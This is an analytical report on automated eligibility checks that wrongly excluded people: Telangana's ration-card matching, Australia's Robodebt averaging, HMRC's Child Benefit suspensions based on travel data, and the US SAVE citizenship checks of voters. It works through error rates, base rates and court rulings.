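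Hyderabad's district supply officer named four-wheelers and large property tax payments as the reasons for rejecting cards, so matching against asset registers clearly mattered there. It is unknown how many of those cars and houses belonged to somebody else. Masood says ASEEM found many needy families whose records wrongly listed vehicles, property tax or government jobs. The court petition listed about ten wrongful exclusions, and the journalists visited three of the families and confirmed that Samagra Vedika had wrongly tagged them.

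### The court orders

The Telangana High Court dismissed Masood's petition in March 2021 because the government had lifted the pandemic lockdown. On appeal, in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), the Supreme Court of India ordered the state on 27 April 2022 to verify in the field every card cancelled under the central government's 2016 instructions, and to consider cardholders' objections without undue delay. The state's Chief Secretary had to file an affidavit on what field checks, if any, had preceded the cancellations. Chowdhury (2022), in *'You Cannot Cancel Before Verification'*, reports that the judges reminded the state at the hearing that the case was "not a luxury litigation" and involved people who depended on rations.

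The order does not mention Samagra Vedika or decide whether a state may use matching software in this way. A home visit is a sensible remedy for the error in Bee's case, since a visitor can look for the car and ask the neighbours. But it corrects only the decision, and the next check can attribute the same car to Syed Ali again unless someone also separates his record from Syed Hyder Ali's, for instance with a manual override like those in Splink.

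The recheck also seems to have been narrower and faster than the court intended. The court wanted all of the roughly 1.9 million cancelled cards verified, but by July 2022 only about a quarter as many families had applied. Hyderabad's office planned to recheck around 163,000 cards in 15 days, or nearly 11,000 a day, although the officer in charge expected rain to delay the work.

Bismillah Bee and at least four other women then took their own cases to the High Court. In November 2023 the court found two of the petitioners eligible. One was Maher Bee, a mother of five whose husband cannot drive because polio paralysed his left leg. Officials had rejected her application in 2021, also citing possession of a four-wheeler. Under the ruling, she was to receive a card only when the state next issued new ones. Bismillah Bee was still waiting in January 2024, more than seven years after losing her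 card.

### What Amnesty could not examine

Amnesty International focuses its analysis on the match threshold. It argues that the state has a reason to set a low threshold and accept more false matches, because the state pays for the system and must show savings. In its presentation to the World Bank, the state put the financial benefits first and mentioned false accusations of fraud only much later. Posidex advertises savings of "a few hundred crores every year", or several billion rupees. Amnesty's account of the incentives is plausible, but it does not show where anyone set the threshold.

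Amnesty tried to find out how the software behaves. The state had already refused journalists' requests for the source code and data formats, saying that the company had rights over them. Indian law allows officials to release commercial secrets if the public interest outweighs the harm, but Amnesty says the officials never considered whether it did. The researchers therefore decided to test EntityMatch, the general-purpose Posidex product on which Samagra Vedika is based. They planned to run it on invented records for which they knew the right answers, and count how often it found true duplicates, how often it excluded eligible families, and whether some groups fared worse than others.

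They gave up after a year because access to EntityMatch cost too much. Even a completed test would have covered only the general product, not the state's version, which has its own data and possibly different settings. Outsiders therefore have no measured error rate for Samagra Vedika and cannot say whether it harms some communities more than others, as Amnesty suspected it might. Posidex did not reply to Amnesty's findings before publication.

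### The government's answer

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's IT department, says that home visits left decisions to officials' discretion and led to corruption, and that Samagra Vedika is transparent and accountable. The complaint about corruption has substance. Maher Bee buys subsidized rice that dealers have diverted and resell at 10 rupees a kilogram instead of three. But checking whether her family owns a car does not prevent dealers from diverting rice.

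The government has said that the technology "never misses the right match" and produces the fewest false positives. Ranjan claimed in 2019 to be able to produce a person's entire digital footprint from a name with about 96% accuracy, according to The Reporters' Collective (2020). South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reports that, after the investigation appeared, Ranjan said the algorithm now filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, compared with 84% before.

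That figure measures how well the system catches ineligible applicants, not how many eligible ones it rejects. The two invented systems below both catch 95% of ineligible applicants.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Ineligible applicants rejected | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Eligible applicants | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Eligible applicants rejected | 900 (1%) | 4,500 (5%) |
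| Share of all rejections that are wrong | 8.7% | 32.1% |

The government has also said that it attributes a vehicle or house to the wrong person in under 5% of cases, and that it has corrected most of these errors. If a "case" means a cancelled card, 5% of 1.86 million would be up to 93,000 households, six times the 15,471 that the recheck had approved by July 2022. Ranjan says that several departments tested the system on samples and found very high accuracy, but the state has not published data that would let anyone check this. The recheck's approvals also make it hard to believe what Ranjan told South First, that Al Jazeera had found only "a single case" of a genuine applicant being excluded.

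### The unified card

A new state government kept Samagra Vedika when it invited applications for food cards in early 2024. It also used ward-level scrutiny and field surveys, according to Deccan Chronicle's *New ration cards being issued after 10 years in TG*. By July 2025, about 9.56 million households held cards, including more than 560,000 new ones, according to South First's *‘No bribes, no brokers’* (2025). In August 2026, the state launched cards with QR codes for 10.5 million families.

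The present dispute is about a larger system. In May 2026 the Chief Minister, A. Revanth Reddy, ordered officials to create a "unified card" showing every benefit a resident receives. Deccan Chronicle's *Revanth Moots AI-Based Unified Card For Citizens In Telangana* lists the aims as tracking benefits, profiling people with AI and making welfare more transparent. Reddy also asked officials to explore a state identity number. The plan would add data from a 2024 survey that recorded caste and political information, and remove the "human interface" from welfare delivery.

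The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, and ASEEM asked Reddy in July to halt the plan. They argue that only the legislature can authorize such a collection of data, according to South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop ‘illegal’ unified card plan* (2026). They want each department to keep its own records, and a person to review any case before the state denies a benefit. They also want an audit of Samagra Vedika, a halt to its use until a law governs it, and compliance with the Supreme Court's order, by then four years old.

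Taking people out of the process might reduce bribery, but it would also remove anyone who could notice that a rickshaw puller has no car. One proposed use is to send death certificates automatically to the pensions database so that the state can remove pensioners who have died. A false match would stop a living person's pension. In Haryana, which uses a different system called Family ID, the chief minister admitted that 44,050 of the 63,353 pensioners removed through it were eligible. A 102-year-old man whom the system had listed as dead held a wedding procession to prove he was alive.

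Food card records may soon affect voting as well. Telangana Today's *Telangana HC takes up plea on Family Register Certificate* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Telangana High Court began hearing challenges to a new family certificate, which the state wants voters to be able to use as proof of eligibility. The petitioners say that officials issue it based solely on the food card. If so, a family that lost its card because of somebody else's car could not use the certificate to stay on the electoral roll.

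## Australian and British benefits checks that filled gaps with assumptions

In Telangana, officials refused Bismillah Bee a food card because software had matched her husband to a stranger's car. An agency can also draw a false conclusion from an accurate but incomplete record of the right person if it fills the gap with an assumption. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government knew how much benefit claimants had earned in a year but not in which weeks, so it assumed they had earned the same amount every fortnight. In 2025, the British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), had records of parents booking flights out of the country but none of their return, and took this as a sign that they had emigrated. Neither scheme used a language model. The Australian scheme applied a fixed formula, and British staff acted on matches between two government databases.

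### A year's pay divided by 26

People on unemployment and student benefits in Australia tell Centrelink, the government's benefits service, what they earn each fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight depends on those earnings. The tax office had only a total from each employer, usually for the whole year. The Robodebt scheme compared the two. When the tax office's figure was higher than the claimant's, Centrelink asked the claimant to explain the difference. If the claimant didn't reply or could no longer find the payslips, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

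In a hypothetical case, a person earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other 13 with no income. Claimants in this example can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit (the free area) and lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that (the taper).

| | What happened | What averaging shows |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in each working fortnight | A$1,000 | A$500 |
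| Pay in each benefit fortnight | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit lost in each benefit fortnight | A$0 | (500 − 150) × 0.5 = A$175 |
| Debt over 13 benefit fortnights | A$0 | 13 × 175 = A$2,275 |

The total for the year is A$13,000 in both columns. The claimant reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the formula produces a debt of A$2,275.

Averaging can also understate a debt. If the same person had claimed benefit all year, topping up irregular work, the correct reduction would be A$425 in each of the 13 working fortnights, or A$5,525. Averaging would take A$175 from all 26 fortnights, or A$4,550, which is A$975 too little, because it applies the free area to fortnights with no earnings. Unemployment benefit exists largely for people who move between work and benefits, and the false debts arise among them because the formula counts some of their wages in weeks when they earned nothing.

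A statistical office that fills in missing values by a published method usually wants a total for a whole population, where errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Centrelink billed each person separately, so an overestimate for one person was not corrected by an underestimate for another.

### Robodebt's scale and the Royal Commission

Before Robodebt, Centrelink staff investigated about 20,000 income discrepancies a year and often asked employers for payroll records. At the scheme's height, Centrelink sent about 20,000 letters a week. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Some of these people had probably been overpaid benefits, but the government could not tell from an average who they were or how much they had been overpaid.

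The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Social security law tied a person's benefit to income in particular fortnights, so a debt calculated from a yearly average generally had no legal basis. Government lawyers had warned of this in 2014, before the scheme began, but the proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging. The Commission also heard from the mothers of two men who killed themselves after Centrelink pursued them for debts.

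The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. It later refunded the money it had collected and cancelled the remaining debts. A class action settlement added A$112 million in 2020. The claimants' lawyers sought more money after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence about what officials knew. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

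### From a booked flight to a stopped payment

About 6.9 million British families receive Child Benefit, which pays £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each additional child. The claimant must generally live in the United Kingdom. After a parent claims for a newborn, HMRC may have no further contact with the family until the child turns 16, so a family that emigrates without telling anyone can keep receiving the benefit for years. HMRC initially estimated that it lost £10 million to £30 million a year this way.

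To find these families, HMRC turned to travel records held by the Home Office, the ministry in charge of borders. The fullest account of what followed is the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the body that audits government spending for Parliament. In the rollout that began in August 2025, a case went through these steps:

1. HMRC gave the Home Office the claimant's name, National Insurance number, birth date and address.
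2. The Home Office looked for the claimant in airline passenger data and told HMRC if the person seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more.
3. HMRC removed claimants who had died, no longer received the benefit, worked abroad for the Crown or were already under investigation.
4. Staff suspended the payments of those who remained and sent a letter asking for proof of residence within a month.
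5. Staff then restored the payments or ended the claim, depending on the evidence. If no reply came, they ended the claim.

The second step is the weak point. Airlines send the data before departure, so the records include people who cancelled or missed their flight. Britain does not collect border control data when people leave, and the Home Office could not share its data on arrivals through the systems it used. The rollout also covered only flights, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry had an outward journey in the data but no return. So did a family from Belfast that flew home to Dublin and drove across the border.

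The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data could not show on its own where anyone lived. Emigration was one of several possible explanations for a missing return flight, and HMRC stopped the payment before finding out which applied.

*The Detail*, a Northern Irish investigative news site, exposed the problem together with the Guardian. Its article *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted* describes a mother who lost the benefit over a trip to Norway that she never made, because the wedding she was going to had been cancelled. Another mother had missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis. In a third family, a child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate.

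HMRC wrote to Tina Pearson, a single parent in Yorkshire, saying that she had moved to Spain, a country she had never visited. She had no passport and had not booked a flight. She took the letter for a scam and ignored it until her benefit money failed to arrive. Pearson suspected identity theft, but the Home Office's databases had mixed up people's records before, so this may have been a false match like the one in Telangana.

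### The payroll check

In a 2024 pilot, experienced HMRC staff had also checked the department's own Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records, which show the tax that employers deduct from wages, before suspending anyone. A claimant with a continuing job in Britain during or after the supposed absence had probably not emigrated, so staff dropped the case without contacting the family. The check could not help the self-employed, and it required judgement because a company director or someone with an international employer can be on a British payroll while living abroad.

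HMRC moved this check to the end of the process for the rollout. Ministers told Parliament in one answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, that the check was "inadvertently omitted". In another answer on Parallel Parliament, they said HMRC had left it out "in order to streamline the process". The National Audit Office traced the decision to a workshop in May 2025. The experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were not available in time, and HMRC considered the check too difficult for their temporary replacements. So the omission was deliberate, although HMRC's own auditors later found that nobody had formally assessed the risk.

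Another change was accidental. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout went back five years, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started. Some parents therefore came under suspicion for absences that had ended before their child was born.

Restoring the payroll check would not have prevented most of the wrongful suspensions. A simplified version that HMRC ran in October and November cleared 5,327 claimants. Staff confirmed another 8,829 as eligible by other means, and those families would probably have lost their payments temporarily even with the check. The pilot included the check, yet 1,411 (39%) of the 3,656 claimants whose payments HMRC suspended turned out to be eligible, so suspending payments before asking questions was already harming eligible families before the check was removed.

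### What the auditors counted

By October 2025, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. The National Audit Office compared the results with the pilot by counting every match HMRC investigated, including those the payroll check removed. The figures are from April 2026.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
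| Confirmed eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The 527 people cleared by the payroll check in the pilot kept their payments, but the 5,327 cleared in the rollout had already lost theirs. In the most widely available summary of the findings, the National Audit Office told journalists that HMRC had suspended "over 8000" eligible claimants without warning. That number appears to be the 8,829 in the table, which excludes the 5,327. Adding them gives 14,156, or 59% of everyone suspended.

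HMRC attributes the lower share of ineligible claimants in the rollout to an emergency measure. After the complaints began, it let people confirm by telephone that they lived in Britain, without sending documents. The auditors agree that this probably made the check easier to pass, so some of the 14,156 may have been ineligible. The five-year window probably also lowered the share, since a person who spent a few months abroad four years ago has had plenty of time to return.

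The number of ineligible claimants is uncertain too, because it includes people who never answered. In January 2026, HMRC told MPs that about 5,600 claimants had not responded to letters, calls or other contacts, and that it deemed them to have left the country, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*. HMRC again filled a gap with an assumption, although with better reason than before. A family living in Britain has a strong incentive to reply once its money stops, and most claimants had several months to do so. Still, in the pilot, HMRC reversed about 14% of its findings of ineligibility on appeal, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

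The errors were much more common in Northern Ireland. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), reported to Parliament's Treasury Committee in September that 744 of the 826 claimants investigated there (90%) were eligible. As in the hospital records, people's risk of an error depended on what information the system lacked about them. When HMRC later examined Northern Irish claimants who had travelled to places other than Ireland, it found about as many ineligible claims as elsewhere in the UK.

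### Why 4.3% became 39%

In December 2025, hardly any of the suspended claimants seemed to have done anything wrong. In *Child Benefit*, Treasury minister Tomlinson (2025) told Parliament that HMRC had confirmed 14,994 of them as eligible by the end of November. HMRC had found only 1,019 ineligible, and The Detail reported the ineligible share as 4.3%. The latest figure is 39%. The table compares HMRC's first numbers with those it published after checking them.

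| Position at the end of | Version | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | First | 14,994 | 1,019 | 7,781 |
| November 2025 | Corrected | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| December 2025 | First | 17,048 | 1,109 | about 5,600 |
| December 2025 | Corrected | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| February 2026 | Corrected | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| July 2026 | Latest | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

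Timing explains most of the difference. HMRC could close an eligible parent's case within days if the parent phoned or appeared in its payroll records. A family that had moved to Australia was unlikely to phone, and HMRC could close its case only after waiting for a reply and getting none. The first cases to close were therefore nearly all eligible. The number of claimants found ineligible barely changed between November and December, then rose by 8,600 in the next two months.

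The 4.3% figure also comes from dividing the ineligible cases by all 23,794 cases, which treats every open case as eligible. Dividing by closed cases alone raises it only to 6.4%, because the closed cases were so unrepresentative. A more careful reader in December could have said that the final share would be between 4% and 37%, depending on how the 7,781 open cases were decided.

Even 37% would have been slightly too low, because HMRC had also miscounted. Its early totals included cases that staff had initially screened but never opened as enquiries, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarizes a letter Marks sent in March. This inflated the number of eligible claimants by about 4,200 in both November and December. HMRC's statisticians found the error when they checked the data, and also corrected the number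 of claimants affected in Northern Ireland from 346 to about 800.

Marks told MPs that the exercise had therefore been "more effective" than the interim figures suggested. That is true of the ineligible claims, but the corrections barely changed the figure for eligible families. News reports in December said HMRC had wrongly suspended 63% of claimants, close to the latest figure of about 61%. HMRC's own forecast, in an internal document obtained by The Detail, was further off, predicting that 64% would prove ineligible.

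The old numbers were also still used after the correction. *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), in which Parliament's Public Accounts Committee invited evidence for an inquiry by July, still included HMRC's January statement that it had reinstated over 70% of the initial cases.

### HMRC's defence

HMRC has apologized for the rollout but not for using the travel data. It says the first rollout protected about £60 million. The alternative would be to ask all 6.9 million families to confirm regularly that they still live in Britain, whereas the travel data let HMRC contact fewer than 2% of them. The argument has merit, since more than 9,000 ineligible claims is a substantial number and the auditors want HMRC to keep trying such methods, with better supervision.

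The £60 million comes to about £6,450 for each ineligible family, or roughly three years of payments at current rates for a family of average size, so it must include money from well before or after the enquiry. HMRC had expected to save £128 million in the first year. It originally forecast £366 million over five years, but Marks now expects less than the roughly £350 million announced in the 2024 Budget.

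These savings also do not justify suspending payments before asking families about their eligibility. If HMRC had given everyone four weeks' notice, each ineligible family of average size would have received about £158 more. The total for 9,300 families would have been about £1.5 million, or about 2.5% of the claimed savings, and HMRC could have tried to recover it. Suspending payments first saved that sum but also stopped payments to more than 14,000 eligible families, in many cases for weeks. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long reinstatement took on average.

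HMRC, however, took the pilot as support for immediate suspension, because 61% of the suspended claimants had proved ineligible. The cost formula for match thresholds also applies here. At 61%, suspending first does less harm overall if wrongly stopping an eligible family's money is less than about one and a half times as bad as paying an ineligible family for the same period. At the rollout's 39%, it would have to be less than about two-thirds as bad. HMRC never stated such a ratio. Its equality assessment, written before the rollout, called the effect on eligible claimants a "small additional administrational burden", which leaves out the loss of income.

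HMRC also stresses that no computer decided to end anyone's entitlement. Marks made this point in a letter quoted in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025), and the auditors received a similar assurance about the suspensions. Human involvement distinguishes the scheme from Robodebt, whose software could calculate a debt without a person examining the case. But staff add little protection if they suspend a payment because a flight is missing from the records, without checking the payroll.

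The new process is the strongest part of the defence. Since March 2026, HMRC has checked the payroll first and given claimants at least a month to reply before suspending payments. If they don't respond, they have another month before HMRC ends the claim. The travel data now cover ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC also excludes Northern Irish claimants who travelled to Ireland and children born after the absence.

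By 27 July, HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under this process and closed about 650. It found nearly half of the closed cases ineligible, which Marks compares favourably with the 39% in the first rollout. It is too early to make that comparison, for the same reason that the 4.3% was misleading, although the final share may well be higher this time. HMRC also plans to extend the period over which it looks for absences, to recover some of the lost savings. It made the same change by accident in 2025, but now promises to exclude absences from before the family claimed.

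### Who had to prove what

Australian law required the government to show that a person owed money, but Centrelink presented an average and left the claimant to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from 2010 or 2011 and from employers that no longer existed. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in March 2017 that an average did not establish a debt and that a claimant had no duty to prove there was none. The government did not appeal but continued to send similar demands to other people for more than two years.

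HMRC had a better case than Centrelink for asking claimants for evidence, because living in Britain is a condition of Child Benefit and claimants are supposed to report a move abroad. It can also suspend payments when it doubts someone's eligibility. But HMRC already had much of the evidence. It could have found thousands of its claimants' jobs in its own files, whereas Centrelink would have had to ask an employer which weeks a claimant had worked.

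Instead, it asked parents for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from their doctor. For travel to most European countries, HMRC sent an untested 14-page letter with 73 questions. A return ticket is easy to produce after an ordinary holiday, but the mother who never went to Norway had none, and a family that drove home from Dublin would have had no ticket for crossing the border.

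To get compensation, claimants also had to prove that the suspension had caused them financial loss or distress. HMRC restored the missed payments in full, but by April 2026 it had paid only £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. It cites the low sum and the small number of complaints as signs that the harm was limited. Both may also be low because parents who had just spent weeks proving where they lived did not want to start another claim.

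The Detail reports that, before the second rollout, an advice organization suggested HMRC simply ask people whether they had made the journey. The new form lets them declare that they did not travel as planned, but they must still send evidence that they live in Britain.

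## US citizenship checks and the choice of which source to believe

HMRC held payroll records that could have cleared thousands of parents, but it stopped their payments before checking those records. The order in which an agency consults its records matters at least as much in the United States, where the federal government now checks voters' citizenship against databases that sometimes conflict. Often both entries were correct when a clerk made them. An immigrant who got a Social Security number before becoming a citizen may still be listed as a foreigner in one database and as a citizen in another.

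The checks run through Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), an online service of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Congress ordered its creation in 1986 so that agencies could verify the immigration status of people applying for benefits. According to the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), for nearly four decades SAVE mainly searched DHS files. Officials had to look up one person at a time, usually with an identification number that DHS gives to immigrants. Most people born in the United States have no such number, so SAVE could not verify their citizenship.

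In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to help states find ineligible voters. By late May, DHS had linked its SAVE system to Social Security records, which cover nearly everyone in the country, and had begun letting states upload whole voter rolls. A senior official boasted that his staff had tested and deployed the new version in two weeks, according to ProPublica and The Texas Tribune. According to government figures reported in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), SAVE has since checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential non-citizens. SAVE looks up database entries and does not use a language model.

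### How a search proceeds

A state uploads each voter's name, birth date and full or partial Social Security number. DHS passes these to the Social Security Administration (SSA), whose computers compare them with its records and return a citizenship code. Code A means a US citizen, and code B means an immigrant who may work legally. Some records have no code.

If the code is A, SAVE reports that the person is a citizen and the search ends. Otherwise SAVE looks for an immigration number in the state's upload or the Social Security record. If it finds one, it searches 16 more government systems, and an analyst reviews any case that remains unresolved. If it finds none, the search stops and the state receives a request for more information. *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (Sooknanan, 2026), the trial judge's ruling on the system, notes that states probably don't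 have the immigration numbers either. Under their agreements with DHS, states are then supposed to ask the voter for proof of citizenship.

An invented voter shows how two correct entries come to disagree.

| Year | Event | Social Security record | Immigration record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Gets a Social Security number as a permanent resident | B | Permanent resident |
| 2019 | Becomes a citizen | B | Citizen |
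| 2025 | State uploads its voter roll | B | Citizen |

SAVE's source precedence is reasonable in principle. It accepts a Social Security code that shows a citizen and keeps looking if the code shows anything else. Because immigrants often become citizens and citizens rarely lose their citizenship, an old citizen code is probably still correct, but an old noncitizen code may be out of date. The rule helps this voter only if SAVE can reach the 2019 entry, which requires her immigration number. Around the end of 2025, a DHS official told Missouri that some of the most accurate citizenship information was in DHS's own records, but that SAVE needed a number to search them and staff could not always find it.

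### Why the Social Security records lag

SSA collects citizenship information to run its own programmes, and naturalized citizens do not have to report their new status until they apply for a replacement card or claim benefits. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank, explains in *Trump Administration's Legally Dubious Misuse of Social Security Data* that SSA did not consistently ask about citizenship until 1981, and that about a quarter of its records have no citizenship entry. Auditors estimated in 2006 that the files listed 3.3 million citizens as non-citizens, according to *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center and 13 Organizations* (2025). That estimate is too old to use as today's error rate, because millions of people have since naturalized, updated their records or died.

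In 2024 SSA began to fix the problem by automatically updating the records of newly naturalized citizens with data from DHS. It suspended these updates in March 2025, two months before DHS connected SAVE to the same records. New citizens again had to take their documents to a Social Security office, and the suspension appeared to still be in effect that December. A member of the League of Women Voters in Virginia told the court that they had tried and failed to update their record before the November 2025 elections.

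According to Sooknanan, DHS warned in its internal privacy assessments from July and September 2025 that "shortfalls in data accuracy" in the Social Security citizenship data "could cause incomplete or false results".

### What the counties found

Missouri used SAVE to check about 6,000 voters it already had reason to think might not be citizens. In early November 2025, DHS wrote to Missouri and four other states that some of the voters it had flagged were in fact citizens. Missouri then sent corrected lists to its counties and told them to block everyone on the lists from voting while the state looked into their status.

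Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, received 74 names. The second was that of a man who had registered to vote at his naturalization ceremony with help from one of Lennon's staff. By the time the state revised the lists again in January, DHS had gained access to passport records, which are more up to date for some naturalized citizens. Boone County's list shrank to 33 names, so more than half of the original 74 were citizens. St. Louis County's list shrank from 691 to 133. Because Missouri had searched a selected group, these proportions may not hold for a whole voter roll.

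Texas uploaded its whole voter roll of more than 18 million people, and SAVE flagged 2,724 as possible noncitizens. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune collected results from 97 counties that had tried to verify their lists, and found that more than 5% of the people flagged were citizens. That figure is a minimum because many of those flagged had not answered.

Denton County shows how wide the uncertainty is. Of its 84 flagged voters, 12 proved that they were citizens. Another 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not, but election workers had registered them anyway. Nobody had established the status of the other 58, so the share of citizens among those flagged could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the 58 is a citizen, to 83%, if all are.

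The Texas secretary of state could have narrowed that range without writing to any voters. People who register while getting a driving licence must show the state's Department of Public Safety proof of citizenship. But the secretary's office neither checked the department's records nor told the counties to do so. Some counties checked on their own initiative, and Potter County quickly cleared three of its nine flagged voters this way. Reports of how many of Travis County's 97 flagged voters had already shown the department proof range from 11 (the ProPublica and Texas Tribune investigation) to 65 (The Washington Times, 2026).

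### What 98% accuracy means

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the branch of DHS that runs SAVE, told Congress in spring 2026 that its accuracy had fallen from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025. It also cut its target from 99% to 97%. It gave The Washington Times no reason for the lower target, but told Congress that cases had become more complex and that many experienced employees had left.

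Staff reached the right answer in 98% of manual reviews. Manual review is the last stage of a search, so this figure leaves out the many millions of voters whose search ended with a Social Security code, and those for whom SAVE found no immigration number. The most common mistakes involve people born abroad as citizens who never got a document to prove it, and children who became citizens automatically through a parent. Changing the order of the sources would not help these people if no source records their citizenship.

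The figure also doesn't give the share of flagged voters who are non-citizens, which a county clerk with a list of names needs to know. Suppose a state has 1,000,000 registered citizens, of whom 50,000 are naturalized, and 500 registered non-citizens. Suppose also that SAVE wrongly flags 1% of the naturalized citizens and no other citizens, and correctly flags 90% of the non-citizens.

| | On the roll | Flagged |
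|---|---|---|
| Citizens by birth | 950,000 | 0 |
| Naturalized citizens | 50,000 | 500 |
| Non-citizens | 500 | 450 |
| Total | 1,000,500 | 950 |

Of the 950 people flagged, 500 (53%) are citizens. Yet SAVE is wrong about only 550 people on the whole roll (the 500 citizens and the 50 non-citizens it missed), so it is more than 99.9% accurate. Most of the flags are wrong because naturalized citizens outnumber non-citizens on the roll by a hundred to one. If 5,000 non-citizens had registered instead of 500, the same system would flag 4,500 of them, and citizens would make up 10% of the list.

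These rates are invented. SAVE has flagged about 0.04% of real voters, less than the 0.09% assumed here. But registered non-citizens do seem to be rare. Seven states with about 35 million voters in total reported roughly 4,200 flags, or 0.01%, including mistaken ones.

In a court filing, DHS (2025) argued that 2,724 flags among 18 million Texans showed that an error was unlikely to affect any of the plaintiffs. That would be a fair point about voters picked at random. In the example, a random citizen has a 0.05% chance of being wrongly flagged, but a naturalized citizen's chance is 20 times as high. The League's members included naturalized citizens who said that Social Security still listed them as foreigners, and their chance would be even higher.

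A list that is 53% wrong is still useful for deciding whom to check. Non-citizens are more than 900 times as common among the 950 as on the roll as a whole, which is a good reason to search driving licence and passport records for those names, but not to remove them without further checks. By the formula used for match thresholds, removing all 950 unchecked does less harm than keeping them only if leaving a non-citizen registered is more than about 1.1 times as bad as removing a citizen.

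### Who makes the decision

The government's main defence is that SAVE removes nobody. Sauer (2026), in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court*, the federal government's request to the Supreme Court, argues that SAVE only reports whether the government can confirm a person's citizenship and "never definitively asserts" that someone is not a citizen, so any harm to voters comes from the states. USCIS told Putterman (2026), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, that when SAVE flags someone who claims to be a citizen, its staff check the case manually before the results go to the state. The manual searches can extend to paper records.

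SAVE does find people who should not be registered. Polk County, Florida, confirmed that 69 flagged voters were non-citizens and removed them, and states have used the system to identify hundreds of thousands of dead people on their rolls. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, who wants the government to add tax data, told The Washington Times that 98% accuracy was good for a government programme.

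The distinction between "not a citizen" and "not confirmed" is important, but DHS does not keep to it. According to ProPublica, a tally from late August 2025 classed 0.04% of voters as non-citizens, separate from the 3.1% whom SAVE could not find or for whom it required more information. By March 2026 DHS had flagged more than 25,000 names and referred more than 20,000 to its investigators, since falsely claiming citizenship when registering is a crime. It is hard to see why a person should face a possible criminal investigation if the government has asserted nothing about them.

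The states did not act as a second check either. Missouri suspended voters before looking into their status. When reporters asked its secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, whether that was a problem, he said it was a "good point". The Texas secretary of state's office said it had not reviewed the flags because it isn't an investigative agency, and passed them to the counties. Denton County followed instructions and removed everyone who missed the deadline for sending proof of citizenship, although its elections administrator suspected that most of those flagged were citizens. The Anderson County clerk gives people "many chances" before removing them. A naturalized citizen who overlooked a letter could therefore lose their registration in one county but keep it in another.

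Critics object that this makes voters responsible for errors in files they have never seen. They also warn that searches by the last four digits of a Social Security number can confuse people with the same name, the kind of error that affected Bismillah Bee's husband in Telangana.

### The lawsuit and the missing agreement

The League of Women Voters, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and several citizens sued in September 2025. On 22 June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan set aside the expanded system. She held that it disclosed Social Security information unlawfully, broke the Privacy Act's rules on public notice and was arbitrary. DHS switched the system off, but in July a court in Florida ordered DHS to restore some features for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio, which had secured them in an earlier settlement.

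On 4 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one against suspending Sooknanan's ruling while the government appealed, partly because the government had raised its central arguments too late. Three weeks later the Supreme Court suspended the ruling, with three justices dissenting. Its order, *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026), allows DHS to run the expanded SAVE until the appeal and any Supreme Court review are over.

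The majority reasoned that Sooknanan's ruling prevented checks on individual voters, which federal law permits even in the 90 days before an election, when it bans systematic removals. Justice Jackson objected that the majority had not considered the harm to recently naturalized citizens, who might lose their registrations or have to prove their status. As of late September, no court in the case had decided whether the Social Security data meet the Privacy Act's standard of accuracy. Sooknanan left that claim open because she had enough other grounds for her ruling.

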